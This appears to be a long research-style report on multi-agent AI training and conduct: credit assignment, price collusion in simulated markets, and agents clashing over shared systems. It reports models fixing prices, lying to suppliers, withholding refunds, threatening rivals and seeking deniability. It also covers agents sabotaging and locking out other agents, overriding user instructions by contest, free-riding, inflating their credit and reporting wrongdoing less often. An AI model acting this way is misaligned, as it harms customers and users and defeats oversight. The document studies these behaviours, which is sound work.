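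Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same problem in language models. They studied ReMA, in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a maths problem. The two share weights but have different prompts, and both train on whether the final answer is right. To measure how much a step mattered, they blocked the model's attention to it and checked how far the next step's probabilities shifted.

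The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planning agent had written. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%. Across seven maths benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 52.0%, compared with 55.1% for one model of the same size trained alone. In longer training, the pair's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

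Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the idling to ReMA's version of GRPO, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. Each turn of a correct attempt therefore gets a weight of one half if the attempt has two turns, but only one sixth if it has six. Early in training, attempts with an idle agent took fewer turns, so training reinforced them more strongly.

The paper's formula implies that short attempts get a larger penalty when they fail, not a smaller one as stated in the paper, because dividing by a smaller number makes penalties larger too. The bias should therefore favour idleness only among attempts that beat the group's average. It could still favour idleness early on, when a strong planner often succeeds alone.

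Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by turns, gives each step credit for its influence on the next one, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the old work makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one. The average over the seven benchmarks rose to 58.4%. With a 14-billion-parameter model it was 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for a single trained model.

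The first two parts both seem to matter. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.0% when the researchers restored the division and to 52.5% when they removed the influence credit, although these drops are only three and four problems. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, since a misleading step can change what follows as much as a helpful one, so the reward for the final answer has to correct for that.

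### Difference rewards for language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward directly. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's score with its own solo score.

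In tests with GRPO, this method beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 combinations of model and maths benchmark. All four models improved on MATH500, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, but one model's accuracy on AMC23 fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the method used more computation than the shared reward, so the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

The theory also gives little reason to expect a large gain in this set-up. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the solo score doesn't depend on what the Thinker did. Their proof that the subtraction can reduce noise compares it with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. The Solver also answers again when it works alone, and luck in that second answer adds noise. Li and colleagues adjust the credit further before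 training on it, which may account for some of the results.

A difference reward should help more when it keeps the teammates' actual work fixed, because their good or bad luck then affects both the actual and counterfactual scores and cancels out. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) similarly measures the value of a single message by rerunning the team from the point where the message appeared, with the earlier conversation unchanged. This avoids training a second model to predict each message's value, but it requires more runs.

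### Lead agents and their helpers

Some developers avoid the problem by training only the lead agent and keeping the helpers fixed, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with its Kimi K2.5 model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how a lead agent in such a system can still go wrong if it gets a bonus for parallel work, by starting helpers that do nothing useful. Moonshot added a separate finishing reward to counter this.

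Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared training only the lead agent with training everyone. Their lead agent sends helpers to research parts of a question and combines their reports. A judge model labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful, using the correct answer and the helper's actual search results. The label then determines whether the helper receives the team's advantage:

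| Report | Team advantage of +1 | Team advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The researchers then scale the helpers' advantages so that attempts with many helpers don't dominate training. They tested each method on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. The last column counts sequential steps, including only the longest helper's steps when several run at once.

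| Training | Right answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Everyone, credit by report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

After training with shared credit, the helpers wrote fewer useful reports and slightly more misleading ones than before. All three trained versions started from the same model and used the same data, so this is direct evidence that how a team divides credit changes what its members learn. But the gain in right answers is small, at one percentage point over the starting model. The report figures may also overstate the new method's benefit, because it trained on labels from the same kind of judge that scored the reports.

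The method does little to discourage laziness. An inconclusive report counts as neutral, so its writer still gets full credit when the team succeeds. After training, about 59% of reports were neutral.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* gives helpers a difference reward instead. The method masks one helper's work in a finished attempt and checks whether the answer is still right. The lead agent gets credit based on the average of its helpers' positive contributions, which discourages it from starting useless ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 32.6 on four research benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a similar system with a shared reward. The method also rewards valid tool calls, so the two systems differ in more than how they assign credit.

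On MuSiQue, one of those benchmarks, the paper reports accuracy of 47.0% with neither kind of credit, 47.6% with credit for the lead agent only, 48.0% with credit for the helpers only and 50.8% with both. This suggests that better instructions and better reports depend on each other.

After training, 13.0% of helpers improved the result and 4.4% harmed it. The other 83% or so made no difference by this measure, and the paper suggests that much of their work was redundant or neutral. But two helpers that find the same essential fact both score 0, so the measure may overstate how much work was wasted.

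Training also has to assign credit to the lead agent's own plan. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes one field of the plan at a time, runs the original and changed plans, and compares their rewards. As with helpers, testing one at a time can miss fields that matter only in combination.

### A larger team without individual credit

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) show in *Avalon-M1* that a shared reward can be enough to train a team. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a whole organisation, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. The agents share weights, files and a message board, and every token any agent writes gets the same team advantage. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

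The agents stayed active. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Two features of the training may explain this. Each update used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, enough to average out much of the noise in a shared reward. There was also a time limit, so a team earned fewer points if some of its agents were idle.

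Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, so their result doesn't show that a shared reward is better than individual credit. They caution that a shared reward may not work for teams of hundreds. Much of the team's gain came from writing more text. A single agent with the same number of tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain, although the team finished about three times as fast.

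The training also unintentionally made agents less likely to report wrongdoing. The researchers tested the model at several stages in three scenarios where agents could join in wrongdoing or report it. The agents almost always refused to take part, but in two scenarios they largely stopped telling anyone outside the team. When they had a chance to take control from a human committee, they reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards. In a scenario about a cyberattack, reporting fell from 77% of runs to none. In the third, about a falsified safety report, it fell from 68% of engineers to under 40% and then partly recovered.

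Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. That is plausible, but they had no comparison model trained to work alone, so the shared reward may not be the cause.

### When agents compete for credit

Individual credit creates a different risk if agents can gain it at each other's expense. Suppose the developer divides the team's score of 10 among A, B and C in proportion to their difference rewards of 6, 1 and 0. B gets a seventh, or 1.43. If B secretly spoils half of A's work, the team scores 7 and A's measured contribution falls to 3. If nobody traces the damage to B, its measured contribution stays at 1, so its share rises to a quarter of 7, or 1.75. A true difference reward would remove this incentive, because the team would have scored 9 without B and B's reward would fall from 1 to −2.

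But developers can't always measure a true difference reward. Suppose they estimate B's contribution by deleting its messages from a finished attempt. If B leaves clear notes in the shared files, the team scores 10 with the messages and 9 without them, so B gets 1. If B instead shares information only in its messages, the team still scores 10, but the score without them might drop to 3. B's reward then rises to 7, although the team has gained nothing. This breaks the condition in Li and colleagues' proof, because B's actions have changed the score that the developers subtract.

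Anderson predicts that rewards for apparent contribution could lead agents to exaggerate their share, hide their work so that others can't take it, or free-ride. For example, research agents that can see each other's code might learn to make their own changes hard to follow if training reinforces whoever contributes most.

The experiments above show only one of these three behaviours, free-riding, and they show it under a shared reward. Anderson predicts all three under contribution-based rewards but cites no case of agents learning them that way. Free-riding is the least obvious of these predictions, because an idle agent would get no reward if its contribution were measured accurately. It would be rewarded only if it could make itself look useful.

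Credit-claiming is easier to foresee because one existing method rewards it directly. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked the Thinker and the Solver to rate themselves and each other. A higher rating brought an agent more credit when the answer was right and more blame when it was wrong. Suppose an agent inflates its rating enough to add 0.05 to its reward when the answer is right and subtract 0.05 when it is wrong. If the pair is right 80% of the time, the agent gains 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03 on average. Inflating the rating therefore raises an agent's average reward whenever the pair is right more than half the time. The effect is small because most of the reward still depends on whether the answer is correct, but Li and colleagues warn that agents could exploit such ratings.

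*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) avoids ratings by making agents bid for turns. An agent's bid is the fraction of its later reward that it passes back to whoever acted before it. If the last agent bids 0.6 and the team receives a reward of 10, that agent keeps 4 and passes back 6. An agent gains nothing by overstating its work, but one that acted early can receive credit for a success it did not contribute to.

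Anderson doubts that adding another language model to look for bad behaviour would solve the problem, because agents that benefit from the behaviour would learn to hide it better. Wu and colleagues' judge is less exposed to this problem than a judge that hands out rewards, because it checks reports against the helper's real search results, and its "helpful" label can protect a helper from blame but can't earn it credit when the team fails. A helper could still gain by making a misleading report look inconclusive, since it would then share in the team's successes.

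## When do agents told to make a profit collude against their customers?

In July 2026, an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol ran a simulated vending-machine business against two rival agents. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), who quotes the news site TechCrunch, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

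Whether such a cut pays depends on what the seller loses later. Suppose 24 customers come each day, they all buy the cheapest bottle, and sellers with the same price share them equally. A seller that keeps to the $2.15 floor sells 8 bottles and makes $5.20 a day. If it drops to $2.14, it sells all 24 and makes $15.36. If its rivals then start a price war the next day that permanently ends everyone's profit, the cut gains the seller $10.16 once and costs it $5.20 on every later day.

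More generally, let n sellers with equal costs share a total daily profit of π at the agreed price. Let δ, which works like the discount γ in training, be the weight a seller gives to the next day's profit compared with today's. It may be below 1 because the seller prefers money sooner or because the market might close. A seller that keeps to the agreement expects

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / [n(1 − δ)]

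A seller that undercuts by a cent gets almost all of π today and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Daily profit at the floor | Profit on the day of the cut | Smallest δ that sustains the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7.80 | $15.36 | 1/2 |
| 3 | $5.20 | $15.36 | 2/3 |
| 8 | $1.95 | $15.36 | 7/8 |

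If δ is the chance that the market opens again tomorrow, the market will last 1/(1 − δ) days on average. The agreement then holds if the market is expected to last at least as many days as there are sellers. Sol had told its rivals that they would all sell out within a couple of days. If competition had ended after those two days, undercutting would have been the better choice for any of the three sellers with enough stock. But they were competing for a simulated year, so a lasting price war should have cost Sol far more than it gained by undercutting.

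Collusion also depends on how quickly rivals notice a price cut. If they take two days, the seller that cheats collects the whole profit twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n. The smallest δ that sustains collusion then rises to about 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight. Agreements are therefore easier to keep when agents can check every price in every round.

Sellers can collude without being told to. When δ is high enough, the high price is an equilibrium even though each seller cares only about its own profit. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, because a seller can't gain by charging more than rivals who sell at cost. Rewarding each seller for its own profit therefore makes collusion possible but doesn't determine whether it happens. Rewarding the sellers for their combined profit would be worse for customers, because it would make the monopoly price their shared goal.

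The threat of punishment is weaker support for a price agreement when agents know which day is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut made on that day, so the agreement should fail then. That removes the threat that sustained it the day before, and so on back to the first day. If agents still keep up a price agreement in a market with a known end, something other than this calculation must explain it, such as habit or a failure to plan that far ahead.

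### Two sellers that cannot talk

Programs much simpler than language models have learned to keep prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews this work, including experiments by Calvano and colleagues in 2020 with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn. Separate Q-learning programs, each trained on its own profit, could reach prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. How stable those prices were depended on timing and on what each program could observe.

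These programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether ready-made language models would also collude. In their main experiment, as described in the August 2026 revision, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit after each round, and wrote plans and insights for the next one. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

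The two products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. With a cost of 1 per unit, the researchers' demand formula gives these benchmarks:

| Situation | Price | Each seller's profit per round | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sellers compete in a single round | 1.47 | 22.3 | 94 |
| One owner controls both | 1.92 | 33.8 | 73 |

If its rival charges 1.92, a seller earns the most in that round, 41.2, by cutting its price to about 1.66. If the cut leads to competitive prices in every later round, it is profitable overall only when δ is below (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain here than between two sellers of identical goods, who need a δ of at least 0.5.

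Fish and colleagues tested two prompts in 21 runs each, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level under both. Each prompt put long-run profit first and encouraged the agents to explore different strategies. One added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

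The prompt that repeated the profit goal led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the maximum. When asked whether undercutting usually sells more, agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes, so the added fact about lower prices does not explain the difference.

### Do they fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues then looked at the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

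A model's written plans may have little to do with the prices it sets, so the researchers tested the link directly. They restarted runs from an early round, erased an agent's insights, and replaced its plans with a single sentence. With sentences that, for example, advised against drastic price drops, the next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, over 3,024 trials. With sentences about undercutting, it was 0.038 lower on average, over 4,032 trials. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it comes from changing one sentence for one round.

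The agents also reacted to each other's prices in a way that Fish and colleagues describe as consistent with rewards and punishments. But the punishments look weak. With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. Agents tended to stay near their own last price, so the response to a lasting 10-cent cut would build up to about 2 cents.

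By the demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would face a rival at about 1.87 and make about 39 a round, compared with 34 if it kept its price at 1.92. The regression mostly reflects ordinary price movements, and a large cut might have provoked a harsher response. Still, it suggests that the high prices depended more on the agents' reluctance to cut than on any real threat of retaliation.

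The main findings also held with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, with unequal sellers, and in auctions. These experiments show that a shop owner can get collusive prices without asking for them. But they all gave a stated goal to models that were already trained, so they don't show which part of the training is responsible. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this and say that models might pick up such behaviour from published writing about antitrust.

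An owner who asks a model whether it will collude might not get an accurate answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Three to eight sellers

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents with identical wholesale costs colluded in a pricing game in which each maximised its own profit. Collusion should be harder to sustain with more sellers, because each has a smaller share of the profit to protect. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

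Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. The board showed any price cut immediately, which makes a price agreement easiest to keep.

Anthropic attributes the collusion to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model tend to choose the same action, so competition between them can disappear. If an agent expects its rivals to match any price cut in the same round, it expects the cut to win no customers and only reduce its profit on each sale. However, similarity doesn't always favour cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time.

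Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with identical costs should also charge the same price when they compete fully, and that price should be close to cost. Anthropic describes the silent agents as colluding but doesn't give the price they matched or the number of runs. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

Agents can also hurt customers without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which language-model firms with memory divided the markets for several goods among themselves without communicating. It also reviews work in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

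### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, built a simulation in which agents also have to find suppliers, manage stock and answer complaints, as real businesses do. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, and the headline figure is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the agents know their competitors are AIs, but human names conceal which model runs which machine.

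Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, quotes the prompt, in which the agent is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and should "do what it takes to maximize profits".

Opus 4.6 set a record on the single-player test in February 2026, and Andon Labs found that it behaved badly more often than earlier models. In the Arena, it told one competitor that it and another seller were "coordinating pricing to avoid a race to the bottom". It proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. reports that the partner it named was GPT-5.2, and that Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude Opus 4.5 also competed. The price of water rose to $3.00, and Opus 4.6 wrote that its coordination had worked, according to Futurism.

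It also deceived the people and agents it dealt with. It lied to suppliers about buying only from them. It steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. After promising a customer a $3.50 refund, it noted in its reasoning that it had not sent the money, debated whether to pay, and leaned towards keeping it because "every dollar matters".

Anthropic was not sure how much of this behaviour came from the prompt, but advised developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximise one narrow measure. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists practices seen in the three models, including price cartels, lies about refunds and the use of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

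### Removing the business training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026, gives a partial explanation. The training of Opus 4.7 had included work on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind in Opus 4.8. The model was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated.

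| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Weaker bargaining and lost caution probably explain only part of the drop. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its working memory filled up faster and it had to replace its history with summaries more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and often left its machine nearly empty, neither of which has much to do with being too trusting. Its balance was 73% lower than Opus 4.7's at Max, but 27% lower at High, where the memory problem was smaller.

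Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models. In one case, it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they left the agreement, telling one seller that it "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". A price war is the punishment that sustains the agreement in the calculation above.

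The model sometimes refused to collude, but mostly because it might get caught. It called one proposal "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds.

An honest agent could make a cartel more stable because other sellers can rely on its promises, so training against lying does not by itself protect customers. Sol's betrayal harmed its partners but gave customers a slightly lower price, and repeated betrayals would lower prices further. Nobody has tested whether Opus 4.8's greater honesty made its cartels last longer.

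### Fable 5 and Opus 5

The improvement did not last in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it again lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five Arena runs with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still earned less than either of them.

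In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But Andon Labs found that its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

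Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how detectable an act is rather than how harmful.

Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned to date on an automated audit of its behaviour. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), published a few days later, reports that in Andon's tests the model fabricated supplier bids, broke truces with competitors and ignored refunds while setting a new record.

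The record, an average of $11,182, comes from the single-player test. TechFeed reports that in the Arena, Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 behind them at about $3,200. Sol had proposed the $2.15 floor and then undercut it.

The audit and the vending test can both be accurate. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, such as helping with misuse, while the Arena puts a model under pressure to make money for a simulated year. A model can behave well on average across many situations and still behave badly under that pressure, which is the situation that would matter most to a company that wants an agent to run its sales.

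### Did the training cause it?

The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is the closest thing to a test of whether training causes deception in a frontier model. The developer removed a specific kind of training because of its effects, and an outside tester then saw less deception. This also fits the controlled bargaining experiments, in which a small model became less honest after being rewarded for its own gains.

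But Opus 4.8 also did better on honesty tests unrelated to business, such as whether it reported flaws in code. Removing the business training might explain that too, or Anthropic might have improved honesty by other means, which could account for some of the change in the vending tests. Anthropic's account does not include a comparison of two copies of the model that differ only in whether they had the business training.

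Anthropic also removed two kinds of training at once, practice at business and practice against adversarial agents. The first might have taught Opus 4.7 to lie while the second taught it to resist scams. In that case, Anthropic could have kept the second and lost much less money. But resisting manipulators may also have taught the model to treat everyone as an opponent. Finding out would require comparing four versions of one model, trained with both kinds of practice, with neither, and with each alone.

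The evidence about cartels is weaker than the evidence about lies. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices without the training, so that training can't be the only cause. The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment kept prices high with only a profit goal in the prompt. Results from Fable 5 and Opus 5 don't settle the question either, because these later models may have received some of the new business training that Anthropic said in May it was working on, which was meant to keep its models honest.

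The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Anthropic reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 could tell real usage data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Being better at spotting tests may partly explain why Opus 4.8 behaved better, but it can't fully explain it, because Mythos Preview also scored 79% and still lied and formed cartels.

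Models can also behave worse when they recognise a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, compares lying in Vending-Bench to lying in the board game *Diplomacy*, where deception is part of play. On this view, a model may compete ruthlessly because it is playing a game, or behave well to impress the graders.

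That is a fair objection to using the Arena to predict how the same models would treat real customers. It applies less to the pricing results, because a model may not treat high prices as wrong, and would then have no reason to price differently in a real shop. A better test would give agents the same profit goal in markets they can't distinguish from real ones, and compare their prices with what competing sellers would charge. It would also vary the instruction to do whatever it takes, since neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has shown how much of the misconduct would remain without it.

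## What happens when agents with separate tasks share the same systems?

Agents that sell against each other know they have rivals, but in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three agents fought over a piece of software even though nobody had told them about each other or asked them to compete.

Three agents, all copies of the same Claude model, each had to port the same Python backend to a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth that all three could access. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested, observing the agents for four hours each time.

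Every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Agents locked each other out, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' processes, and disguised their code as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended by truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

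### Why the sabotage escalates

In a simple model, each agent gains by reinstalling its own version more often than the others do. Suppose three agents reinstall their versions at random times, and the latest version installed is in service. If one agent reinstalls x times an hour and the other two reinstall y times in total, the first agent's version is in service x/(x + y) of the time. If each agent reinstalls once an hour, each gets a third of the time. An agent that increases its rate to ten an hour gets 10/12, or 83%. Once the others do the same, each is back to a third, but they now reinstall 30 times an hour in total instead of 3. An agent that locks the others out reduces y to zero and gets 100%.

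An agent has a reason to stop only if its objective makes each step costly. If being in service all the time is worth V and each installation costs the agent c, it tries to maximise

V·x/(x + y) − c·x

With n identical agents, the equilibrium is x = V(n − 1)/(n²c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. An instruction that only names a target language assigns no value to c, because an interrupted service or another agent's lost work doesn't count against success. A model's earlier training can supply some of the missing penalty. For example, Mythos Preview reasoned that locking the other agents out would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

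If an agent gave the other agents' success half the weight of its own, V and the rate of reinstallation would fall by only half, because one agent's time in service is time that the others lose. To end the fight, an agent has to care about the harm the fight does to the people who need a working program, or recognise that only those people can choose the language.

### Why abler models were not always gentler

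The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. A more capable agent can take control of a system sooner, but that skill does not include working out what the other agents want. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

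A truce can also leave a user without what they asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The Rust agent looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. Holding a contest was much better than sabotage, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their users.

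Every run used three copies of one model, which may make agreement easier. A model that backs down might lose to a more forceful model from another developer. It's also unclear from Anthropic's account whether Mythos 5 learned to make truces from training aimed at cooperation or from something else. The experiment compared finished models under a stated goal, so it can't show which rewards caused them to behave differently.

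### Copies that fail together

The same study found that copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of the code the same name. Similarity helps agents match prices, as in Anthropic's pricing game, but it is dangerous when the shared choice is bad.

Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake. If they choose independently, an average of 1.5 agents make it, and the chance that ten or more make it is about one in a million. If all 30 always make the same choice, the average is still 1.5, but there is a 5% chance that every agent makes the mistake. Testing agents individually would give the same 5% error rate in both cases.

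Anthropic observed agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

The formula for the migration fight also describes this queue, with x as the number of requests. If ten agents compete for 100 places worth 1 each and lose 0.001 per request, each sends 9,000 requests and gets ten places, the same number it would have got if everyone had sent ten requests. During training, a developer could deduct a penalty of 0.9 for each request, which would lead each agent to send about ten. The right penalty depends on what a place is worth to the agents, so a cap on requests enforced by the system may be easier, and it also works on agents that somebody else trained.

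In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. With the payoffs that Piche and colleagues used, an agent that plans to defect only in the last of ten rounds expects 32 points if the other agent always cooperates. If the other agent is a copy with the same plan, both get 28, less than the 30 they would get by always cooperating. If both try to defect first by starting in the ninth round, both get 26.

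Agents can avoid collisions by working on separate files. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and left most of their proposed changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. The games were bad in every case, so these results don't show that better coordination produced a better product.

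### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Most people who share a budget or a calendar have compatible interests, even if they can't all have their first choice. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether agents could find reasonable compromises in such cases. They compared three arrangements: a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other, a silent team without direct messages, and a single coordinator that served everyone.

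They built 77 scenarios in four environments:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers each want a change merged before a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment for each of them and rebook the patient it displaced.
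- Friends place a group food order or make a group booking, and one of them has a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, this is the share of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment.

| Environment | One coordinator | One agent each | Fix that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
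| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | A team lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | A shared priority order, with the last change dropped |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | Stricter instructions about booking |
| Group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – | No checkout with unread messages, plus notes on items and the owner's confirmation |

Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse as a team in all four. Without messages, Opus 5 teams reached only 7% in the computing budget.

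When agents shared a computing budget, the proportion that acted at all fell as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every agent could see that there wasn't enough for everyone, but none had the job of deciding whose work mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and every version improved the result. Leads told to rank the jobs by value did better than the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen.

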